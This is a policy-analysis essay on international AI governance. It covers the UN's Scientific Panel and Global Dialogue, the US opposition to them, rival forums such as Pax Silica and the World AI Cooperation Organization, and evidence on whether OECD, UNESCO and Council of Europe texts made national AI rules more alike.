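The General Assembly's 2024 resolution also encourages tools that show where content came from. One such tool is C2PA, an open technical specification for attaching a signed record of how a file was made and edited. Compatible software in any country can check the signature without asking a regulator, so this evidence is easier to use across borders than safety test results. A single mark could also satisfy several countries' labelling laws if their regulators accepted the same format.

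People can remove a provenance record, for instance by taking a screenshot, so a missing mark proves nothing. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, warned in Geneva that provenance systems could become tools of surveillance unless they protect privacy. Software that detects unmarked fakes can help, but he said it works least well for the people most at risk. France has started a technical project on detection with G7 experts and invited them to contribute to an open-source tool that combines several detectors.

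### Costa Rica's minimal proposal

Costa Rica's co-chair proposed that countries start with "minimal viable interoperability", a short list of things to advance before the UN's 2027 Dialogue, and leave mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates for later. The list overlaps with the priorities of Latvia, which also asked for shared evaluation methods and compatible incident reporting. The UAE's adviser similarly preferred selective compatibility to a single standard.

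Most items on the list could begin without new legislation. The last two columns of the table are an interpretation, since the co-chair did not go into this detail.

| Item | What officials could agree on now | What might need a change in law |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | A glossary for guidance and reports | Legal definitions, such as "high-risk" |
| Comparable risk classes | A table matching one country's classes to another's | Moving a product into a different class |
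| Consistent documents | A common template with room for national additions | Required contents that conflict with the template |
| Compatible incident reports | A core set of questions | Duties to report, deadlines and sending confidential reports abroad |
| Multilingual tests | Joint tests and shared translations | Requiring regulators to accept the results |

No law stops the measurement network from testing more languages, but its own results show that automated graders are least reliable in some of the languages that most need attention. Officials could probably write a good incident reporting form within months, but it wouldn't help much in countries where no law requires companies to fill it in.

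The deadline is ambitious. Faveri and colleagues drew up a roadmap for governments that schedules systems for verifying compliance for years three and four, and integration across borders for years four and five. Costa Rica allowed about a year, though for a shorter list. A glossary and a common incident form are realistic aims for 2027. Comparable risk classes will probably take longer, because officials would have to agree on which products belong together, and companies would lobby over any match that might later bring them stricter rules.

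## Can a forum open to every state agree on common safeguards?

Governments that want different things from AI rules still have to agree on Costa Rica's short list for 2027. A larger membership covers more of the world and gives a forum's decisions more legitimacy, but it also includes more governments that might weaken the result.

### Breadth and depth

Political scientists describe a trade-off between an agreement's breadth (how many states join it) and its depth (how much it makes them change what they do).

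Suppose five countries are negotiating a single safety requirement for AI models, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict). The strictest requirements they would accept are 8, 7, 6, 3 and 1. If all five have to sign, the requirement can't be stricter than 1. The first three countries could agree on 6 among themselves, but developers in the other two wouldn't have to follow it.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known version of this argument in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They used a formal model to argue that a group often achieves deeper cooperation if it starts with the states most willing to cooperate and admits others later than if it admits everyone at the start. If they are right, the General Assembly is a poor place to begin writing AI safeguards, though it may be a good place to get them adopted more widely.

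In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan argued that the trade-off depends on all members having to set their policies at the same level. If they can make different commitments, the five countries could promise 8, 7, 6, 3 and 1, and the least willing wouldn't hold back the others. WTO members already do this with tariffs, since each has its own list of maximum rates.

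Interoperability fits Gilligan's argument well, because it lets countries share evidence and keep their own limits. Brazil similarly holds that interoperability must not mean uniformity. But the trade-off remains for anything that has to be the same everywhere, such as the core questions on an incident form. A form that asked for victims' ethnicity would be a problem in France, which restricts the collection of such data.

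The Assembly could also avoid the problem by voting, since a majority can adopt a stronger text than the least willing member would accept. But a country that loses the vote can still ignore the text, and on AI that country might be the one with most of the leading developers.

### What the Assembly created in 2025

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies, neither of which can make rules. Its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), or resolution 79/325, gives one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Panel publishes one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe the evidence for a safeguard but can't tell governments to adopt it.

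The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year. One of its seven topics is the "interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches, but the Assembly did not repeat its 2024 aim of preventing fragmentation. Each year's two co-chairs write their own summary of the meeting, so governments don't have to agree on the wording.

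Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution. Three of the drafts show what governments were willing to change.

| Version | Wording on interoperability | Planned result of the first two Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision | "Interoperability and compatibility" of approaches | A chapter on AI in a wider review of UN digital policy |
| Third revision, June 2025 | Unchanged | A separate resolution on AI governance |
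| Fourth revision, July 2025 | Unchanged | A negotiated declaration that companies and others could also endorse |
| Final text, August 2025 | Unchanged | "Common understandings" that governments agree in consultations |

The wording on interoperability never changed in these versions, probably because a topic for discussion commits nobody to anything. The planned result changed every time. The second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* provided only for a chapter in the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which the Assembly decided to create both bodies. The June draft was the most ambitious, since it would have started work on a new resolution. The July draft replaced this with "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration. The final text replaced the negotiations with consultations and dropped the declaration. The drafts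 don't show who asked for these changes, but they suggest that governments were happy to discuss common rules and wary of committing to a document.

Other parts of the resolution got stronger. The second revision had described one of the Dialogue's topics only as "capacity gaps". The final text expands this into a paragraph on developing countries' access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills. It also requires Panel candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, where earlier wording had only encouraged them to. The negotiations therefore added detail on helping poorer countries but not on making rules compatible. Helping poorer countries was a priority of the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries.

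### What the Panel found

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, counts over 40 types of governance instrument and calls them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and insufficient. It adds that these instruments rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs.

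This is weaker support for the UN's argument than it may seem. The Panel seems to use "fragmented" to mean scattered and incomplete, and its section on governance gives no example of two countries' rules clashing. The Panel also cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the claim about fragmentation, but Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's two co-chairs, led that report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

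The finding on effectiveness matters more for common safeguards, because governments that don't know which safeguards work could spend years agreeing on a bad one. The Panel also says evaluators need to assess the whole system in use. This makes a universal test harder to design, since the same model may have different tools and users in each country.

The Panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, and says it would complement existing forums. This endorsement is cautious, and it comes from a body the UN created. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the Panel has yet to settle how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Britain had raised a similar concern in February, when it asked the members to publish rules for writing reports, using evidence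 and handling disagreements.

Still, the Panel can work faster than diplomats. By September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, the Panel had published a brief on AI agents that described it. A shared account of a recent failure is useful even to governments that disagree about what to do next. The Panel also plans a brief on which governance instruments work, which could help governments choose safeguards worth sharing.

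### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers. Only 75 countries belonged to any of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisory body had counted in 2024, so the Dialogue reached at least about 80 countries that those smaller groups had left out.

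It produced no binding result and was never meant to, as GDN Online reported at the time. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI could do a lot for development, if countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
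- Developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries should cooperate on "inclusive and interoperable approaches".

None of these is a safeguard that a laboratory could test or a regulator could enforce. The last one is partly circular, because the co-chairs say cooperation is needed to "identify areas of possible convergence". The co-chairs were also summarizing what they had heard, and no government had to sign the summary.

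Delegations' statements differed on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, while the Group of 77's statement did not mention human rights. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and spoke for it at the Assembly in February, but its own statement in July went further than the group's, as the trade-off between breadth and depth would predict.

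Before the meeting, the co-chairs collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments may therefore find it easiest to agree on access to AI. Such a deal would help poorer countries and could equip regulators to make more use of foreign evidence, but it wouldn't create a common safeguard.

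Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. They point out that experts had already documented many of the harms under discussion, and that the UN has no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They are right about the UN's authority, but some of the 163 delegations might have stayed away, or sent lawyers to block the text, if the meeting could have created such commitments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) also describes how the inclusivity that gives the process legitimacy makes agreement harder.

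The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to hold consultations "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. But governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the summary of the Geneva meeting quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

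Child safety is probably the best candidate for a specific agreement. It came up repeatedly in Geneva, and the G7 leaders had called for safer online services for minors a few weeks earlier. Most governments already want to stop AI from producing sexual images of children, so they could discuss how to test for this without first settling their differences over free speech or economic policy. A failure in May would be damaging, because no later Dialogue has a date yet and the Assembly may decide the future of both the Panel and the Dialogue at the review in September 2027.

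### The American reversal

The United States led the Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024. That September, still under President Biden, it joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact, which committed the Assembly to creating the Panel and the Dialogue. Within 18 months, it had voted against the Panel's members.

The change was gradual. The United States let resolution 79/325 pass by consensus when the Assembly adopted it in August 2025, seven months into President Trump's second term. It did object to another text that morning, forcing a vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and casting the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

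A month later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The UN launched the Dialogue the next day.

When the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the Panel's 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called both the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour,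 according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The result shows how isolated the United States was, though 72 of the 193 members did not record a position. It also shows that the Assembly doesn't always need American consent. But while the Assembly can appoint scientists by itself, it can't test an American company's models or make that company report incidents. A similar majority for common safeguards would therefore have much less effect.

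Eight days after the vote, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said again that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva in July, where she talked about AI adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta describe the country as absent from the Dialogue or peripheral to it, and "peripheral" is more accurate.

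In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly broke with the US government's position by urging the UN Security Council to help establish AI safeguards. Amodei also asked for common testing standards. Kratsios replied that worries about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

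American policy has been more consistent on institutions. The 2024 resolution didn't create any, and the Trump administration opposes them more strongly than anything else. It has not ruled out all technical cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. American officials might therefore accept a common incident form if it didn't require a new UN body to collect the reports.

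But the administration has also objected to the Dialogue, which has no power over anyone. The United States could therefore force a vote on even mild "common understandings" in 2027. Other governments would then have to choose between weakening the text to win American support and adopting a stronger one without it. The weaker text might do more good for rules on training models, since so many leading developers are American, but the stronger one would probably be more useful for rules on how people use AI.

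China supports the UN process more reliably, but it may not want strict common rules. After the February vote, its representative urged the Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". If both powers avoid common limits on frontier models, one by rejecting the forum and the other by preferring different topics, wide participation by other states can't make up for it.

### Smaller groups and rivals

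Smaller groups mostly haven't agreed on much more about AI than the UN has, which suggests that the trade-off between broad membership and deep agreement doesn't depend mainly on how many members a group has.

| Group | Who joined | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | A declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI |
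| G7 summit, June 2026 | Seven countries | Yes | No | Nine declarations, including one on children's safety online |
| Pax Silica, June 2026 | 24 signatories | Yes | No | Cooperation on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries | No | Yes | An agreement to set up the organisation |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | No | No | Promises on outside testing and incident alerts |

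The G7 has only seven members, all rich democracies, yet its leaders didn't mention their own Hiroshima reporting process in their June texts, according to Tanner and colleagues. They did commit to moving towards an interoperable framework for protecting children online. The United States and the European members disagree about AI regulation, so the group's small size doesn't help much on frontier AI. Similar preferences among members matter more than a small membership.

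The Paris summit of February 2025 shows that a broad text can also lose the support of countries that want more from it. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. A weaker text might have persuaded the United States to sign, but it would have given Britain even less reason to do so.

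The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is closer to a common safeguard. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. The promise of alerts is directly relevant to problems like the Medicare breach and suggests that a small group can be more specific than the UN. But even with only six governments and ten companies, the signers kept wide discretion over outside testing.

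The World AI Cooperation Organization may become a more lasting rival. Premier Li Qiang of China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement during a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). He was arguing for worldwide cooperation, but his objection also applies to an organisation of 29 countries, or to the G7.

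The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025. Ten more partners, including the EU, Costa Rica and El Salvador, joined at the June 2026 summit. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

Costa Rica had helped lead the negotiations on the UN's Panel and Dialogue, and El Salvador was about to co-chair the Geneva meeting. Their membership of Pax Silica is evidence that countries do not have to choose between American and UN forums. Small countries can join both, though each extra forum takes up the time of their few diplomats and officials.

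So far, these groups mostly supplement the UN. None of them has written binding AI rules that conflict with another group's, so a company doesn't have to comply with both a Pax Silica test and a Shanghai one. Smaller groups can try out ideas before bringing them to the UN, much as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended. For instance, the Paris Call's signers could design an incident alert, use it for a year, and then offer a working version to everyone else. They would have to let others join and consider requests for changes.

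Further fragmentation is more likely to come from technical systems than from declarations. During the July meetings in Geneva, a Chinese government research institute launched an initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models, while China remains outside the existing network of government testing institutes. If the two efforts develop incompatible tests, a developer could get two sets of results that regulators can't compare. The United States is also planning a system of credentials to speed up shipments of chips and AI infrastructure, starting with Panama's ports and customs. A rival Chinese system would create practical problems even if every government had signed the same principles.

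The UN could reduce this risk by getting testers from both groups to run the same evaluation and publish how their results differ. This would need far less agreement than a common standard, since the groups wouldn't have to agree on limits or accept each other's certificates. It would be a good use of a forum that includes both China and the United States.

### Guterres's deadline

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also called for credible ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting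 with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the Dialogue and the Panel to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

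The schedule is tight. Governments will have two days in New York in May, plus the consultations around them, and then the review in September. The Secretary-General can't make them negotiate, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep the deadline.

Common safeguards have some support. Participants at the Barbados summit called for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Britain wants a single set of global safety standards and plans to pursue it through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. The G20 has far fewer members than the UN and includes China and the United States, but the United States can object there too.

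Some parts of Guterres's proposal are much harder to achieve than others. Common evaluation methods are the most realistic, because countries could use the same tests and set different limits, as in Gilligan's argument. A common baseline is harder because it would set one minimum for everyone, and the least willing major power could keep it low or stay out. Independent international oversight is the least likely to happen within a year, because it would require the kind of governance structure that the United States has rejected in nearly every UN debate on AI since September 2025.

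## Have international AI texts made national rules more alike?

Guterres wants governments to agree on another AI framework by late 2027. Governments have been adopting international AI texts since 2019, which is long enough to look for effects on national rules. The evidence for those effects is weaker the closer they are to what companies and regulators do.

| Level of effect | What it would look like | Evidence that international texts caused it |
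|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Two laws define an AI system in the same phrases | Strong for the OECD's definition |
| Similar laws | Two laws impose the same duty on the same companies | Weak |
| Compatible practice | One regulator accepts a safety test that a company ran for another | Almost none |

### A fair test

National rules can become more alike for reasons unrelated to any international text. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, for example, legislators in many countries started worrying about chatbots at the same time. A fair test of a text's influence would compare rules before and after it, compare countries that endorsed it with similar ones that didn't, and rule out other causes.

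Suppose 20 countries endorse a text that recommends telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, and 20 similar countries don't. At the start, four of the endorsers and three of the others have a law requiring this. Five years later, 14 of the endorsers and 11 of the others do. The endorsers gained ten laws, but the others gained eight without endorsing the text, so two is a better estimate of its effect than ten. Even two could be too high if two of the endorsers sell mostly to the EU and copied EU law.

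People use "the Brussels effect" to describe several kinds of EU influence. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf distinguishes four, one of which is EU law applying directly to foreign companies. A Brazilian firm might change its product because the AI Act covers its European sales, but that wouldn't change Brazilian law.

When nearly every country has adopted a text, as with the UN resolution, there is no group of non-adopters to compare with. The best substitute is to check whether national rules grew more alike on the topics the text covers than on those it leaves out.

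National rules can also become more alike without getting better. For example, every country could end up with no rules at all. Political scientists separate the degree of convergence (how much the variation between countries shrinks) from its direction (whether the average rule gets stricter or laxer). None of the studies below runs the whole test, so the grades in the table rest on partial evidence.

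### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The OECD adopted its AI principles and a definition of an AI system in May 2019. Its council revised the definition on 8 November 2023, partly because of generative AI, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both from 2024, follow the revised version closely.

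| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | "machine-based system" | Same | Same | Same |
| Its objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| What it does | Makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", including "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
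| Its effects | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness" | As OECD 2023 |

The 2019 wording suited recommendation systems better than systems that generate text. Adding "content" extended it to generated text and images, and "implicit objectives" covers goals that a model learns in training without anyone writing them down.

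In 2021 the European Commission proposed to define AI as software built with any of the techniques on a list and working towards "human-defined objectives". The final AI Act has no such list and uses almost all of the OECD's 2023 wording, which is too close a match to be a coincidence.

But influence ran in both directions. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD made its revision in anticipation of the Act. The European Parliament had put "explicit or implicit objectives" into its draft in June 2023, five months before the OECD's council adopted the phrase. Twenty-two EU countries are also OECD members, so many of the same governments had a say in both texts. The OECD seems to have been as much a place for them to agree on common wording as the source of that wording.

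American legislators copied the definition too. Congress put the 2019 version into a law on AI research almost word for word, and Biden's 2023 executive order then used that law's definition. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, Texas's 2025 law and California's frontier AI law all use variants of the 2023 version, with its "explicit or implicit" objectives. The states could have taken it from the OECD or the EU, and the wording doesn't show which. The copying wasn't universal, though, since Faveri and colleagues cite a finding that state governors' executive orders on AI define the term inconsistently.

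South Korea's legal definition of AI partly resembles the OECD's. China's generative AI measures define their subject by what it produces, such as text, images and video. Japan's law describes AI as technology that substitutes for human abilities such as reasoning and judgment. This is surprising because, according to the United Nations transcript, Yoichi Iida said Japan based its law on the OECD's principles, but a government can evidently adopt those principles without the OECD's definition.

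Definitions of general-purpose AI offer a comparison, because the OECD's recommendation doesn't define that term. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found 52 definitions of the term or close equivalents, such as generative AI, in 17 jurisdictions. More than two-thirds don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Countries' definitions therefore seem to match better where the OECD supplied one. The comparison is imperfect because general-purpose AI is a newer idea in law. The AI Act has also defined it since 2024, and other countries have mostly not copied that wording.

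Even identical definitions can cover different systems in practice. The AI Act makes autonomy part of its test for AI, whereas the OECD mentions it in a separate sentence about how systems vary. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude basic data processing and some simple prediction systems, which another regulator might include. Laws that share a definition can also impose different duties. A hiring tool is an AI system under both the AI Act and Texas's law, but only the EU will require a conformity assessment before a company can sell it.

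### How many countries the main texts reach

Under the OECD's principles, AI should benefit people, respect human rights, and be transparent, safe and accountable. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 38 OECD members and eight other countries have signed up to them. In June 2019, the G20's leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's, so China and Russia have endorsed much of the same text. Neither set of principles is legally binding.

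UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reaches more countries. Golpayegani and colleagues say that 193 countries signed it and that all recognised countries reached consensus on it. This slightly overstates the agreement. UNESCO's members adopted the text together at a conference, so the figure of 193 mostly reflects UNESCO's membership, and the United States was not a member from 2018 until 2023. Governments apply the recommendation voluntarily.

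UNESCO can influence national policy through a questionnaire that helps governments find gaps in their AI laws and institutions. Chile, one of the first countries to complete it, updated its AI policy and proposed an AI law in May 2024. But the bill sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, and Chile also belongs to the OECD. UNESCO, the EU, the OECD or others could have influenced the bill, so a list of countries that legislated after working with UNESCO wouldn't show what UNESCO achieved.

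The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of the three texts that can bind governments. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May.

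The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU has ratified but isn't a member, so the treaty still needs four more, including at least three from members. If those came before Christmas, it would take effect in April 2027.

Participation outside Europe is uneven. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven non-member countries helped negotiate the convention, none of them African. Five of the eleven have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Four of the five Latin American negotiators have not, which fits poorly with the UN's idea that governments will adopt rules they helped write.

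Ratifying the convention can also change very little. The EU declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, which it had passed two years earlier. The convention also lets each party choose between applying its obligations to companies and taking "other appropriate measures", so two countries could fully comply and still give companies different duties. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second.

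Switzerland may become the best test of the convention's effect. Bologa's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that Switzerland plans to implement the convention by amending existing laws, while Norway is incorporating the AI Act. Norway has to adopt most EU rules for the single market anyway, so its new law will be weak evidence of the convention's effect. If Switzerland adds duties that it had no other reason to adopt, that would be good evidence that the convention changed Swiss law. The two countries would also show that states can sign the same treaty without adopting similar laws.

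In 2021 international AI governance seemed to be consolidating around the OECD. The G20 had drawn on its principles, and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies, had put its secretariat there. The OECD still gained influence after that, as its revised definition of AI spread and the partnership merged with its own AI work in 2024. But the G7, the Council of Europe and the UN all produced new texts after 2021. Governments usually took basic terms from the OECD, but they didn't settle their rules there.

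### What national strategies have in common

The largest study of convergence covers national AI strategies, the plans in which governments set out their aims for AI. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) found 95 countries with a strategy and analysed 74 strategies publicly available in English. They identified recurring goals, approaches and principles, then recorded which of these each strategy contained.

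| Element | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI, as a principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights, as a goal | 23 |
| National security, as a goal | 15 |

The strategies are similar, but much of the similarity is in economic ambitions that governments would probably have had without the OECD. "Ethical use" is also a very broad category that covers privacy, transparency and trust. Fewer than 30 of the strategies focus on laws and regulation, so most of them provide little evidence of whether countries' rules are compatible.

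The study can't show whether international texts caused the similarity. Only eight of the 74 strategies date from 2017 or 2018, before the OECD's principles. Six of the 74 don't mention ethical use, but that total doesn't show whether mentioning it became more common. The share that mention it could have risen from 25% in the first eight strategies to 100% in the later ones, if all six were among the first eight, or fallen from 100% to 91%, if none were. Faveri and Bhasin chart the number of strategies with each element by year, but they warn that these counts partly reflect how many strategies governments published that year. They also say the causes need more research.

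Mentions of explainability and reliability increased after 2020. This may be because governments were following the OECD's principles, which cover both, but interest in both also grew as AI systems became more capable. The texts' influence is harder to see on human rights, which the OECD and UNESCO both put near the top but fewer than a third of the strategies make a goal. Some governments may have treated human rights as part of ethics instead, so this is only modest evidence that they adopted just the parts of the texts they liked.

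Faveri and Bhasin examined three regional strategies and found that the African Union's had the most in common with its members' own plans. They suggest that governments with few AI experts used it as a template. That is plausible for Kenya's 2025 strategy, but according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*, the African Union was still consulting on its strategy in April 2024, a year after Rwanda had approved its national AI policy. In cases like Rwanda's, the African Union may have borrowed from the national policy.

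Other text analyses are less useful for establishing cause. Golpayegani and colleagues analysed 13 documents using human coding and software that finds recurring topics, but these were international and EU texts, eight of them from EU bodies. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) reviews earlier work of this kind, including a comparison of Chinese, EU and American policies that found significant differences in priorities.

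### Similar subjects, different force

Laws and regulatory guidance are closer to what companies must do. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from 20 jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya. They recorded every provision that covered one of four subjects: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Experts on each jurisdiction then checked the results.

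Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions cover at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Only the EU has binding provisions on all four, and no other jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". A company could find "risk assessment" in a dozen countries' documents but be legally required to do one in only a few.

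"Converge" is slightly too strong a word, because the data are a snapshot from July 2026 and can't show whether the jurisdictions used to differ more. The four subjects also come partly from the EU's Act, the OECD and the G7, so the EU was bound to score well. Neither problem affects the main finding about legal force, because whether a text is a guideline or a law doesn't depend on the categories a researcher uses.

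Japan and the EU show that shared principles don't guarantee similar laws. Both support the OECD's principles, but only the EU's law has penalties. Iida's account of Japan's law is the most direct evidence that the principles shaped national legislation. But Japan had circulated its own draft AI guidelines for international discussion in 2017, two years before the OECD adopted its principles, so it was partly following ideas it had promoted itself.

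Countries outside the OECD's group can also arrive at similar rules. China has never signed up to the OECD's recommendation, although it endorsed the G20's version. Its rules on labelling synthetic content took effect in January 2023, before the EU had passed the AI Act, which requires similar marks. China and the EU were probably both responding to the problem of convincing fakes. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group.

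### Copying the EU

The most obvious alternative explanation for similar AI laws is that countries copied the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) forecast that foreign governments would probably adopt parts of the EU's rules, and that large American companies would apply some of them outside Europe. They were writing about the Commission's proposal, two years before the AI Act became law.

Few governments have followed the EU so far. Bologa identifies Peru, Canada and Brazil as its closest imitators, but only Peru has enacted a law. Canada's bill died in January 2025, and Brazil had not enacted its bill by July 2026. Bills in Kenya, Chile and Nigeria would also require AI providers to assess risks, as the EU does, but none had passed by July 2026. The EU's influence is therefore clearer in bills than in enacted laws. That may change if some of the bills pass, but the EU has postponed its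 own high-risk rules, which gives other legislators a reason to wait.

*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* describes how the Act could spread to other countries but predicts that its influence will be limited. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that the Act is better understood as one approach among several, and that EU lawmakers learn from other governments as well as teaching them. The OECD and the EU shaped each other's definitions of an AI system, which supports Crum's view.

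Weak EU influence rules out one other explanation for similar national laws, but this adds little to the case that international texts made them similar, because few laws are similar. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) warns that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles are gaining ground without the participation of most developing countries, but few of those countries have so far passed laws like the Act.

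### The UN resolution's effect at home

Nobody appears to have measured whether resolution A/RES/78/265 changed national rules. Faveri and Bhasin coded the goals, approaches and principles in national strategies, but not the international texts those strategies cite. Schwab and colleagues recorded references only between the documents in their sample, which excluded non-binding international texts, so their data would not show whether a law cited the resolution. The lack of known examples is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

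The resolution came too late to influence most of the strategies. The Assembly adopted it in March 2024, and governments had published 57 of the 74 strategies by the end of 2023. At most 17 could have drawn on it, and some of the 12 from 2024 probably came out too early to do so.

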